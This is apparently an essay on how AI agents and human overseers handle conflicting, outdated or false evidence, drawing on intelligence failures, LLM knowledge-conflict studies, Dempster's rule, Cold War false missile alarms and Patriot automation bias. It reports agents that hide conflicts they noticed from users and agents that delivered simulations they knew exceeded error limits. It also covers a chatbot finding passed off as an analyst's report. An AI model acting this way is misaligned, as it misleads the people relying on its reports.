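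These results fit those of Carletti and colleagues, whose models followed the more recent source more consistently than the one marked as reliable. The reliability scores in the experiments by Yang and colleagues also had little effect. The tasks and models differ, but the experiments suggest that dates influence models more easily than warnings about quality do. Favoring newer sources would help with an entry like the one for Minab but do harm when the newest page is wrong. It also gives anyone who wants to mislead an agent a reason to put today's date on a page.

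### What date stamps and expiry rules fix

A date stamp helps only if it records when someone observed the fact. The school's entry was reviewed repeatedly, and if each review had reset its date, the entry would have looked current in 2026 even though it described the compound as it was before 2016. An agent can make the same mistake when it rewrites its memory, because a summary written today may contain a figure from last year. The software should store the date of the original observation and keep it with every copy. For the bridge, that is the day the road authority set or confirmed the limit, which may be long before the agent read the page.

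An expiry rule also needs enforcement. According to Cohen's sources, the alerts about Iranian targets worked, but commanders went ahead anyway. A stricter system would block an expired target until someone had looked at a new picture or signed a named exception. Commanders could still override the block, but only target by target rather than for the whole list. When an agent's memory expires, the software could withhold the old value and return a question to look up instead. Models often repeat a plausible value even when it comes with a warning, so withholding it is probably safer than labelling it.

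Rechecking old labels takes extra work, and most checks confirm what was already known. If 1% of labels become wrong each year, about 95 of every 100 five-year-old labels are still right. It makes sense to check most often the labels whose errors would do the most harm, such as the label on a building that someone is about to bomb.

Dates would not have solved everything at Minab. If the pictures from about 2019 already showed the fence, a newer picture alone might not have changed the mind of a reviewer who was sure the whole block was a base. The remedy is to compare pictures over time, or to ask someone who has not seen the label what the building is.

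An expiry rule also doesn't deliver a correction that someone has already written. The analyst's 2019 note would have been enough to take the school off the list if it had reached the target database. Before the Iraq war, the Defense HUMINT Service similarly circulated a warning about a fabricator but did not attach it to his report. A correction has to reach every record that depends on the corrected fact, so each record must keep a link to its source. An agent that has saved "44 tonnes" without noting which page it came from can't tell that a correction to that page applies to its own memory.

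## The Chinese ship report, 2026: a false finding written with a chatbot

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. An analyst had written the report with the help of an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. In this case a language model merged the evidence, whereas the wrong label at Minab was older than the AI tools that displayed it.

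### What CNN reported

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, first reported the episode, citing four unnamed people familiar with it. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises how the intelligence report came about. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. To work out what was on board, the chatbot drew on both open sources and classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions). The analyst also had AI rewrite the answer in the usual format for intelligence reports, and the result circulated within the military.

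According to the CNN text quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed personnel were preparing to board and military planes were in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that AI had helped generate it and that the chatbot had made a mistake. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with the discovery, but this looks like a misreading of CNN's sentence.

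CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to its questions, and Central Command did not immediately respond, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

All of these articles repeat CNN, so they add no confirmation. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence, asking that inspectors general get unrestricted access to examine this case and the Minab strike. Their letter cited public reports, so it adds none either. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material they released does not independently establish either failure. The story therefore depends on four anonymous people who spoke to CNN. They may be right, but nobody outside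 the government can check their account yet.

### What could have gone wrong

It is not public which input was wrong, or whether any was. It is also not public whether the inputs conflicted.

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* writes that the chatbot "made up a conclusion". The senators more cautiously called it a potential hallucination. CNN's wording, that the chatbot "inaccurately identified" the material, could also describe other errors. An intercepted message may have been false or badly translated, and the chatbot may have repeated it accurately, or the message may have been about another ship. The chatbot may also have drawn too firm a conclusion from a vague entry on the manifest, since many goods, such as vacuum pumps and frequency converters, have both civil and nuclear uses.

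These faults need different remedies. If the chatbot invented the finding, a program that searches the inputs for each claim could have caught it. The program would have missed a false claim from an intercept, because that claim would have been in the inputs. If the manifest listed ordinary pumps while an intercept mentioned centrifuge parts, the chatbot should have reported the conflict, and the question is why it reported only one side.

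The second use of AI did harm whichever fault came first. It put a chatbot's answer into the standard report format, which made it look like the work of an analyst who had weighed the sources. If the original answer contained any doubts, the reformatting could also have removed them, just as the words "a single source" dropped out of successive reports on Iraq's mobile plants.

### Three kinds of disagreement

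Experiments show how language models tend to handle conflicting evidence, though they can't establish what happened on the analyst's screen. The results depend heavily on the kind of conflict.

Suppose the haulage firm's agent finds one page that gives the bridge's limit as 44 tonnes and another that gives it as 18. That is a conflict between sources, and the agent has to judge which page to trust. Now suppose it finds only the page with 18, but the model learned in training that the limit is 44. That is a conflict between a source and the model's memory, and the agent has to judge how good its memory is. If the two pages in the first case describe different bridges with the same name, the question was ambiguous and the pages don't conflict, so the agent should give both limits or ask which bridge the firm means.

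Ambiguity of this kind is common. In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) found that over half of a standard set of questions people had typed into Google had more than one defensible answer. The right answer often depended on a date, a place or the exact meaning of a word. An agent that treats such differences as conflicts will throw away correct answers.

The model probably did not learn the ship's cargo on this voyage in training, but it may have learned general associations. Many texts about nuclear smuggling mention a Chinese ship, a war with Iran and dual-use equipment together, and the model could have used such associations to fill in a vague manifest entry. This is a guess, but if it happened, it would be a less obvious kind of conflict between a source and the model's memory, because the source was too vague to clearly contradict what the model had learned.

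### A source against the model's memory

The best-known early measurement is *ClashEval*, by Wu, Wu and Zou (2024). It uses over 1,200 questions in six areas, including drug doses, Olympic records and locations, each with a document that contains the answer. The researchers first asked each model the questions without the documents to get its default answers. Then they altered the answers in the documents, with changes ranging from subtle to absurd, and asked again with the documents included.

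The six models, including GPT-4o, were leading systems in 2024. Wu and colleagues reported that models replaced a correct answer with the document's false one more than 60% of the time, though the rate varied by model. Models adopted a false value less often the further it was from the truth, and less often when they had given their original answer a high probability.

Both tendencies are reasonable, and so is some deference. Suppose a model is right on 80% of four-option questions and a search tool on 95%, with independent errors spread evenly over the wrong options. When the two disagree, the tool is right 80% of the time, the model 17%, and neither 3%, so a model that always deferred to the tool would do well. But on a question where the model is 99% likely to be right, the model is right in 83% of disagreements and the tool in 16%. The model therefore needs an estimate of how reliable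 its memory is on each question, and *ClashEval* suggests that its own probabilities contain some of that information. Wu and colleagues improved accuracy with simple correction methods that use these probabilities.

Subtle errors remain dangerous because they pass both tests. An 18-tonne limit mistyped as 19 looks as plausible as the correct one.

Whether a model accepts a false document also depends on how well the document is written. Earlier researchers had made false passages by swapping one name for another, and found that models tended to keep to the answers they had learned in training. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the swaps had made the passages incoherent, so they had a language model write fluent passages supporting the false answer. Models including ChatGPT and GPT-4 readily accepted the false answer when given only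 such a passage. When they were also given a passage supporting the answer they had learned, they favoured that answer.

The closest recent comparison, a 2026 test by Yang and colleagues, suggests some improvement in current models. Like the earlier test, it mostly set a source against the model's memory, because the agent found no honest page to compare with the false one. Stronger models such as GPT-5.4 adopted about half of the false search values, which is still a lot, and the two tests are not closely matched.

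### Sources against one another

An agent that has several pages, some honest and some dishonest, can compare them, but for a long time models made little use of this. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, gave question-answering systems passages that supported different answers, and the contradiction barely changed the systems' confidence. The radar formula has the same fault, since its stated error does not change when its sources disagree.

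When models do favor one side, they may do so for poor reasons. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) used real web pages that took opposite sides on contentious questions, such as whether a sweetener causes cancer. A page's influence on a model's answer depended mostly on how closely its text matched the question. Scientific references and a neutral tone, which people tend to value, made little difference. If the same held for the analyst's chatbot, a chatty open-source page about nuclear cargo would have counted for more than a dry manifest, simply because it was on the topic.

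A test with real contradictions gave similar results. *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) used 253 cases in which Wikipedia contradicted itself. Models given both passages struggled to write an answer that reflected the disagreement, especially when detecting it required a step of reasoning. For example, one passage might give a man's year of birth and the other his age at an event, so the reader has to subtract to find the contradiction.

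Real searches return false answers alongside answers about different things that share a name, and Wang and colleagues included both in their RAMDocs dataset. Such questions are hard because a model that reports every answer it finds will repeat the false ones, while a model that picks the best-supported answer will drop the one about the less famous namesake.

MADAM-RAG, a method in which copies of a model each read one document and then debate, scored up to 15.8 percentage points higher than ordinary methods on FaithEval, a test in which models must reject false answers. With ten documents and three rounds, the copies alone make thirty model calls, while the ordinary method makes one. MADAM-RAG still fell well short on RAMDocs, especially when one answer had many more supporting documents than another or when there was more misinformation. Debate evidently does not stop models from favoring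 the answer with more documents, so copied pages would probably still lead them to accept some false answers.

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *DRAGged into Conflicts*. They asked what a good answer would look like for each kind of disagreement, and had experts label several hundred sets of search results accordingly:

| What the sources contain | What the answer should do |
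|---|---|
| No disagreement | State the answer plainly |
| Different but compatible facts | Combine them |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | Present the positions neutrally |
| An old fact and a newer one | Give the newer one |
| A true answer and misinformation | Give the true one and leave out the false |

Models of GPT-4o's generation often responded wrongly to conflicting pages, for example by picking a side in an unresolved debate. Asking a model to reason explicitly about possible conflicts before answering improved its responses significantly, though many errors remained. The prompt helps because the reason two pages differ determines whether the model should merge them, choose between them or show both.

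Current models are newer than these datasets, reason far better, and would probably score higher on them. But 2026 studies of agents are less encouraging than the general progress of AI would suggest. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, agents seldom told the user about conflicts they had noticed, and one Gemini model's score on *KC-Bench* varied enormously between domains. A military user could not infer from a model's good results on public web questions that it handles manifests and intercepts well.

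### Two doctors and a tumour

A formula merges evidence the same way each time, but a famous example shows that it can also produce a confident answer that neither source favored.

Dempster's rule comes from work by the statistician Arthur Dempster in the 1960s, which Glenn Shafer developed into a general theory in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976). Each source spreads a total of 1 over the possible answers. Unlike ordinary probability, the theory lets a source assign part of its total to a set of answers, such as "hostile or civil, can't tell which". The rule multiplies every part of the first source's belief by every part of the second's. Each product goes to whatever the two parts have in common. If they have nothing in common, the product counts as conflict, and the rule discards it and scales up the rest:

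$$m(A) = \frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{B \cap C = A} m_1(B)\,m_2(C), \qquad K = \sum_{B \cap C = \emptyset} m_1(B)\,m_2(C)$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two sources' assignments and $K$ is the total conflict.

In 1979 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh applied the rule to a patient with two doctors. One is 99% sure of meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. The other is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The only answer both doctors allow is the tumour, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The remaining 0.9999 is conflict. After the rule has discarded that and rescaled, it gives

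$$m(\text{tumour}) = \frac{0.0001}{1 - 0.9999} = 1$$

Under the rule, the patient certainly has a tumour, although both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely. Zadeh concluded that the rule is unsafe when sources conflict strongly.

Defenders of the rule reply that its result follows from the doctors' opinions. The first doctor gave concussion a probability of exactly zero, and the second did the same for meningitis. If both are right, only the tumour is left. Nobody would object to that conclusion if the evidence came from two infallible tests, one that excludes concussion and one that excludes meningitis. Rolf Haenni made this case in *Shedding New Light on Zadeh's Criticism of Dempster's Rule of Combination* (2005), arguing that the fault lies in the model of the doctors and not in the rule. Real doctors make mistakes, and probabilities of zero don't allow for that.

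Shafer's theory has a way to make room, called discounting. If a source has a chance $\alpha$ of being unreliable, every figure it gives shrinks by the factor $1-\alpha$, and the freed amount $\alpha$ goes to "could be any of them". This table applies the same $\alpha$ to both doctors:

| Chance that each doctor is unreliable | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
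| 1 in 10,000 | 33.0% | 33.0% | 34.0% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47.1% | 47.1% | 5.7% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 49.0% | 49.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 46.9% | 46.9% | 1.0% | 5.3% |

A one-in-ten-thousand doubt about each doctor is enough to lower the probability of a tumour from 100% to a third. With any realistic doubt, meningitis and concussion come out about equally likely, as common sense suggests. If one doctor is more reliable, that doctor's diagnosis comes out more likely. With a 1% doubt about the first doctor and 10% about the second, meningitis gets 90% and concussion 8%.

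Ordinary probability has the same weakness. If the evidence is independent and no diagnosis is favoured beforehand, Bayes' rule multiplies the two doctors' probabilities, which also gives the tumour 100%. Replacing each zero with one in 10,000 again lowers that to about a third. The general lesson, which statisticians call Cromwell's rule, is never to give a probability of zero to something that could be true.

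That reply seems right about the inputs, but it doesn't answer Zadeh's complaint. The rule threw away 99.99% of the evidence as contradictory and returned an answer that didn't show it had done so. A user who saw only "tumour, 100%" would operate. $K$ was available, and a system that displayed it would have warned the user. But $K$ must be read carefully because it doesn't measure only disagreement. If two doctors both give the same five diagnoses 20% each, they agree completely, yet $K$ is 0.8.

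Discounting also requires knowing $\alpha$. Engineers can measure it for a radar, and laboratories can measure it for a blood test. Nobody has a comparable figure for an intercepted phone call about a particular ship, so an analyst who guesses $\alpha$ is still relying on judgement. Still, the table shows that a rough guess gives most of the benefit, since the results for 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 are nearly the same.

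### One answer, an answer with dissent, or no answer

Other researchers changed how the rule handles conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and returns one answer. In 1988, Didier Dubois and Henri Prade proposed assigning each conflicting product to "one or the other". For Zadeh's patient, this puts 98% on "meningitis or concussion", which keeps the disagreement visible. Ronald Yager's 1987 rule assigns all of the conflict to "don't know", so 99.99% of the result is undecided. An agent writing an answer from conflicting evidence also has to choose whether to drop the conflict, report the alternatives or say it doesn't know.

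Each option has drawbacks. A single answer is quick to use, and the agent should get it right when the conflict comes from an outdated page. But when the answer is wrong, the user gets no hint that another source disagreed. Showing the dissent provides that hint, but the answer takes longer to read and leaves the decision to someone who may know less than the agent. It can also create a false balance by presenting a debunked claim as one of two views. If the agent gives no answer, it can't mislead the user, but somebody still has to act without one.

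The bridge makes it possible to put figures on this. Suppose that crossing while an 18-tonne limit is in force would cost the firm £50,000, a needless detour costs £200, and a phone call to the road authority costs £20 and settles the matter. If $p$ is the chance that the limit is in force, the expected costs of a mistake or a check are

$$\text{cross: } 50{,}000\,p \qquad \text{detour: } 200\,(1-p) \qquad \text{phone: } 20$$

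The agent should tell the driver to cross only if $p$ is below 0.04%, and to take the detour only if $p$ is above 90%. Between those values, calling is the best option, so the agent should report the two limits and recommend a call. At night nobody answers the phone, so the driver should take the detour if $p$ is above 0.4%. Saying only "I don't know" would then be harmful if the driver took it as permission to cross.

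This also shows why a single confidence threshold for all questions works badly. The agent could be 99% sure there is no limit and still be wrong to say "cross", whereas 99% would be easily enough to recommend a restaurant.

By this standard, giving one unqualified answer in the ship report was a poor choice. Boarding the ship by mistake risked a conflict with China, as CNN pointed out, and missing a shipment of nuclear components would also have been serious. A merchant ship at 15 knots covers about 670 km in a day, so there is usually far more time to check a report than when a missile is a minute away. The officials who went back to the underlying intelligence finished before anyone boarded.

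Showing the dissent would have helped only if the inputs disagreed, and there would have been no disagreement if the chatbot invented the cargo or had only one false intercept. Listing the source of each claim would have helped in more of these cases. The reader would have found an intercept to check, a vaguer manifest entry, or no source at all next to "components of a nuclear weapons program". The Maritime Executive reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching them.

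## False missile warnings, 1979 to 1983: how independent checks stopped them

The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship re-examined the intelligence behind a finished report. American and Soviet officers did much the same between 1979 and 1983, when their warning systems falsely showed nuclear attacks, but they had only minutes to do it. Neither side launched a missile in response. Unlike disasters, these false alarms give some idea of what works.

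The American system had four command posts. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, was inside a mountain in Colorado, where it analysed the data from all the satellites and radars. It sent its results to Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, and to two Pentagon command centres, one of them a reserve. Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in the Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the other three posts also received some raw data directly from the satellites and from radars that looked for submarine-launched missiles.

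### A test scenario on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack. The data came from a test scenario. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) calls that a distortion. NORAD was testing software on its computers, and the simulated attack reached the live display in a way that nobody could reproduce afterwards.

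*A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) reports that the false warning looked like an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, so nobody could dismiss it as implausible.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a White House memorandum, relayed to President Carter Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation of the false warning. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles launched from submarines, but the radars had detected no missiles and the infrared satellites had detected no launches. Brown noted that both systems were working normally, so the lack of detections was evidence against an attack.

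Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed the mismatch in under a minute, and NORAD's staff noticed it in about a minute. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which is an emergency call among senior officers. The next level of call brings in the president. By Brown's account, the officers rejected the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from when the test data appeared to NORAD's verdict, perhaps because it counts from a different moment.

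By then ten fighters had taken off, along with the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Brown assured Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of the nuclear forces. But PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that missile crews received preliminary launch warnings and bomber crews boarded their aircraft.

The best-known version of the story comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House official. A caller tells Carter's national security adviser at three in the morning that 250 missiles have been launched, and a second call raises the number to 2,200. The adviser is a minute from phoning the president when a third call cancels the alarm. Gates heard this from the adviser. The hour and the figure of 2,200 fit the alarm of June 1980 at least as well.

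Before the alarm, NORAD's officers had asked for a separate computer for testing but did not get the money. Afterwards they got a separate $16 million test facility, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

### Twos in place of zeros

NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them a message in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980, at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. The sequence below draws on the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, and on Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a NORAD talking paper.

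| Minutes after the first false display | What the screens showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command: 2 missiles, then 200 | |
| 2 | | Strategic Air Command sends bomber crews to start their engines |
| 6 | Strategic Air Command: 2,020 missiles | |
| 12 | Pentagon: 200 missiles | |
| 14 | Pentagon: 220 missiles, all of which have already landed | The Pentagon calls a routine conference |
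| 24 | | The Pentagon calls a threat assessment conference |
| 32 | | The conference ends, and the bomber alert ends a minute later |

Strategic Air Command had phoned NORAD soon after the first display, and NORAD had no sign of a launch. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors showed no missiles, the displayed numbers did not change as they would in an attack, and the posts were seeing different numbers.

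The third reason was partly luck. All the false numbers came from one device, which made errors at random. If it had put the same digits into every message, three command posts would have agreed on an attack, but their agreement would not have been evidence of one. NORAD's own screen showed no attack because its data took another route, which also meant that NORAD could not see what it was sending.

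The procedures continued even after officers knew the data were false. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer called the second conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling it triggered other steps. Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD had by then confirmed there was no attack, and it stayed up for hours.

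On 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault, the false warnings appeared again. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's 6 and the reserve centre's 2,020. A software trap installed after the first alarm did not catch the error. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, but bomber crews started their engines again and stayed on alert for 17 minutes.

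NORAD then changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack report, and gave its staff a display of everything they sent out. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Under new rules, in most conditions he first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, so the check could prevent an alert.

### Five missiles over Montana

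Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported the launch of an American missile, then of four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the centre near Moscow that had to validate such warnings, and he judged this one false.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out a probable cause. The satellite, the sun and high-altitude clouds over a missile base in Montana had lined up so that the clouds reflected sunlight that looked like the hot exhaust of a missile.

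This account of Petrov's reasons comes from what he told journalists years later. He had learned to expect a massive first strike, and five missiles were too few. He also distrusted the alert because it was so strong and clear. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he doubted that a target could have passed all "28 or 29 security levels" under those conditions. A group of operators told him that they had registered no missiles, but the protocol required him to go by the computer. He then phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. (Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action", which may only mean that he did not confirm the attack.) According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000), he decided less than five minutes after the alarm began. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* reports that he called the decision partly an educated guess.

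The lack of any detection by Soviet ground radars, which retellings often mention, was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. A missile from Montana takes about half an hour to arrive, and the radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning because they could not detect anything below the horizon. If Petrov decided within five minutes, they would have detected nothing even during a real attack. The small number of missiles reported was better evidence, but relying on it meant assuming that the United States would not open with a small strike.

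It is also doubtful that he prevented a war. The alarm had already gone to the general staff automatically. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) quotes Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, as saying that "nobody would've launched anything based on that information". Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on their own soil. Podvig still thinks contradicting the computer took courage.

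### Heat and echoes

The American rule for confirming an attack, called dual phenomenology, requires detection by two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor within moments of launch. Radars pick up echoes from the missile itself minutes later.

The rule exists because something that fools one kind of sensor seldom fools the other. Sunlit clouds can look like a rocket's exhaust, but they do not return the radar echo of a missile. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported an attack, but there was no rocket exhaust for an infrared sensor to detect. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the American west coast mistook an old rocket falling out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile.

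Suppose that each of two systems wrongly reports an attack once in every 1,000 events that it has to judge. If their errors are independent, both are wrong together once in a million. Now suppose that a fraction $c$ of each system's errors has a cause that fools both. With $p$ for the error rate of one system, the chance that both are wrong is approximately

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = cp + \left[(1-c)\,p\right]^2$$

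If a tenth of the errors share a cause, the pair's failure rate is 0.0001 + 0.0000008, or about 1 in 10,000. That is about a hundred times the rate for an independent pair, and almost all of the failures come from the shared cause.

The number of events shows how much this matters. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, or about 2,470 a year. If each was a chance for such an error, the results would be:

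| Share of errors with a common cause | Both systems wrong | Time between false confirmations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 405 years |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 37 years |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 4 years |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 5 months |

The error rate is invented, but the pattern does not depend on it. Adding a third system would hardly change the 10% row if the same cause could fool that system too.

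In 1979 and 1980, the false data came from NORAD's computers and the device that sent out its messages, not from the sensors. Sensor data could contradict the false data because some readings reached the command posts by a path that avoided the faulty part. The sensors' different physics was therefore only part of the explanation. If the satellite and radar data had come only through that device, having two kinds of sensor would not have helped.

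To address the sunlight problem, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite, in a different orbit, as a backup in 1984. It also detected infrared light, but from a very different angle, so the sun could not dazzle both satellites at once. This made their readings independent with respect to reflections, though a fault in software they shared could still have affected both.

### Luck, calm and minutes

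Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied these alarms, objects that circumstances also helped officers dismiss them. A Soviet missile test at the same time, or a serious political crisis, could have made officers more inclined to believe the screens. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines in a training exercise, and one seemed at first to be heading for the United States. If the chip had failed that day, both the screens and the sensors would have shown missiles.

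Weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were very bad, so calm relations can't explain why the alarm didn't lead to a launch. If Podvig is right, a policy of not launching on a warning alone protected both countries that night.

The record is also too short to prove that checking is reliable. Suppose the alarms of November 1979, 3 June 1980, 6 June 1980 and September 1983 were four independent trials in which the checks worked. If checks fail with probability $f$, the chance of four successes in a row is $(1-f)^4$, which stays above 5% for any $f$ up to about 53%. The documents give better grounds for confidence than the number of successes, because they show what people compared and why that was enough to reject the alarms.

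Checks also take time. Odom wrote that the false radar report of October 1979 had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The conference a month later took nearly six minutes, and the one in June 1980 lasted 32. Requiring two sensors to agree also means missing more real attacks. If each sensor independently misses one attack in 100, a system that needs both to agree misses about two in 100.

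Strategic Air Command could order bomber crews to start their engines on one doubtful signal, which saved time and was easy to undo, but an attack needed orders from much higher up. Even starting the engines had risks. Journalists asked at the time whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and raise their own alert level, and the Pentagon could not rule it out. Brown worried that people who had seen several false alarms would ignore a real one.

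### Separate checks for an AI agent

A check on an AI agent is independent to the extent that whatever made the answer wrong would not also make the check pass. Suppose that the haulage firm's agent has concluded that the bridge's limit is 44 tonnes. It could check this in four ways:

| Check | If the agent misread a page | If the page is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rereads its own context | May catch it | Catches it only if another page disagrees |
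| A second model reads the same pages | Will often catch it | Has the same gap |
| The agent consults another source | Will often catch it | Catches it unless the source copied the error |
| The agent looks at the sign in today's roadside picture | Catches it if the sign is legible | Catches it if the sign is legible |

Suppose out of 100 answers, five are wrong because the agent misread a page and five because the page was false. A second model that caught every misreading would still leave five wrong answers, while a separate source that exposed nine in ten errors of either kind would leave one.

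Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly support this order, but they did not compare all four checks on the same tasks. Self-checking did poorly. Telling agents to check each result made no difference in Kraishan's trials, and asking one model repeatedly adds little. Even a correct self-check may not help. The models that Kawada and Kellis tested often adopted answers they had just rejected.

A second model avoids some of the first model's errors but shares many others, and a false document can mislead both. Adding one is like having a second command post read the same message from NORAD. In the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, a model asked only whether an answer was fabricated rejected nearly as many correct answers as wrong ones.

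The same experiment comes closest to a direct comparison with an external check. The later version, which also checked answers against the tool outputs, cut fabrication by more than a third. But it still used a second model, so not all of the reduction can be attributed to the tool-output check, which would also have missed a false tool output.

Other evidence can reveal errors that such a program misses. In *MemDoctor*, false memories did far less damage when another record or image still supported the truth. But more searching does not necessarily add another source. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, most of the extra searches returned the same error.

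An empirical test is the hardest kind of check to fake, because its result does not depend on what anyone wrote. An agent can run a program it has written on a case with a known result, or compare a simulation it has built with measurements. These tests still require a working instrument. When Yang and colleagues made the code executor falsify its numbers, it introduced errors instead of exposing them.

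The agent also has to act on the result of a check. In a 2026 experiment, some agents correctly found that the errors in simulations they had built exceeded the acceptable limit, but delivered the simulations anyway. At Strategic Air Command, a rule eventually required staff to make the comparison before alerting the bombers. Software can enforce a similar rule by withholding the tool an agent needs to carry out an action until a separate check has passed.

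Few tasks need an independent check at every step. The haulage firm's agent could plan the route and book the driver based on one database entry, because both are easy to undo. The agent would need a legible picture of the sign or a call to the road authority before it sent the lorry onto the bridge.

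## People who supervise merged evidence: automation bias and the duties of oversight

The false missile warnings of 1979 to 1983 did no lasting harm because people compared the screens with other evidence. Armies and hospitals now often work in a similar way, with a system merging the evidence and a person approving the result. But people were also in charge of the Patriot batteries in Iraq that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

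In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) concluded that an automated system run by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems, led the effort after 2003 to make Patriot crews more vigilant.

### What Patriot crews learned to trust

Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower and more crowded airspace, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. In its first instructions to crews, in the 1980s, the Army told them not to use the automatic mode.

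In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used Patriot's automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because missile interceptions happen too fast for people to direct. The Army was proud of the results, and it then cut the crews' training and assigned less experienced soldiers to them. Crews learned to trust the system without question, and the Army's own board of inquiry later criticised their training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 working paper. After the shootdowns, one of the Army's investigators told him he had predicted everything that happened.

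More training would have helped, but it wouldn't have made constant watching easier. General Michael Vane, who asked for the post-war study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it unreasonable to expect anyone to do this reliably. After a long run of correct outputs, operators stop checking. They also get less practice doing the work themselves, so they notice problems later and take longer to understand them.

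People who review a system's outputs may catch a smaller share of its errors when those errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. If reviewers of machine outputs behaved the same way, they would miss 3.5 errors in every 100 outputs from a system that was wrong half the time, and 0.3 from a system that was wrong once in a hundred, so the more accurate system would still be far safer.

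Patriot commanders tried to add a check. After the loss of the Tornado, they left the batteries on automatic but put the launchers on standby, so that someone would look again before a missile could launch. By Hawley's account, the officer directing the batteries on 2 April then said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were on automatic, this had the effect of an order to fire, and a missile hit the F/A-18. Press reports describe an outright order to launch. If Hawley is right, the officer did not know, or had forgotten, that readying the launchers would let the batteries fire.

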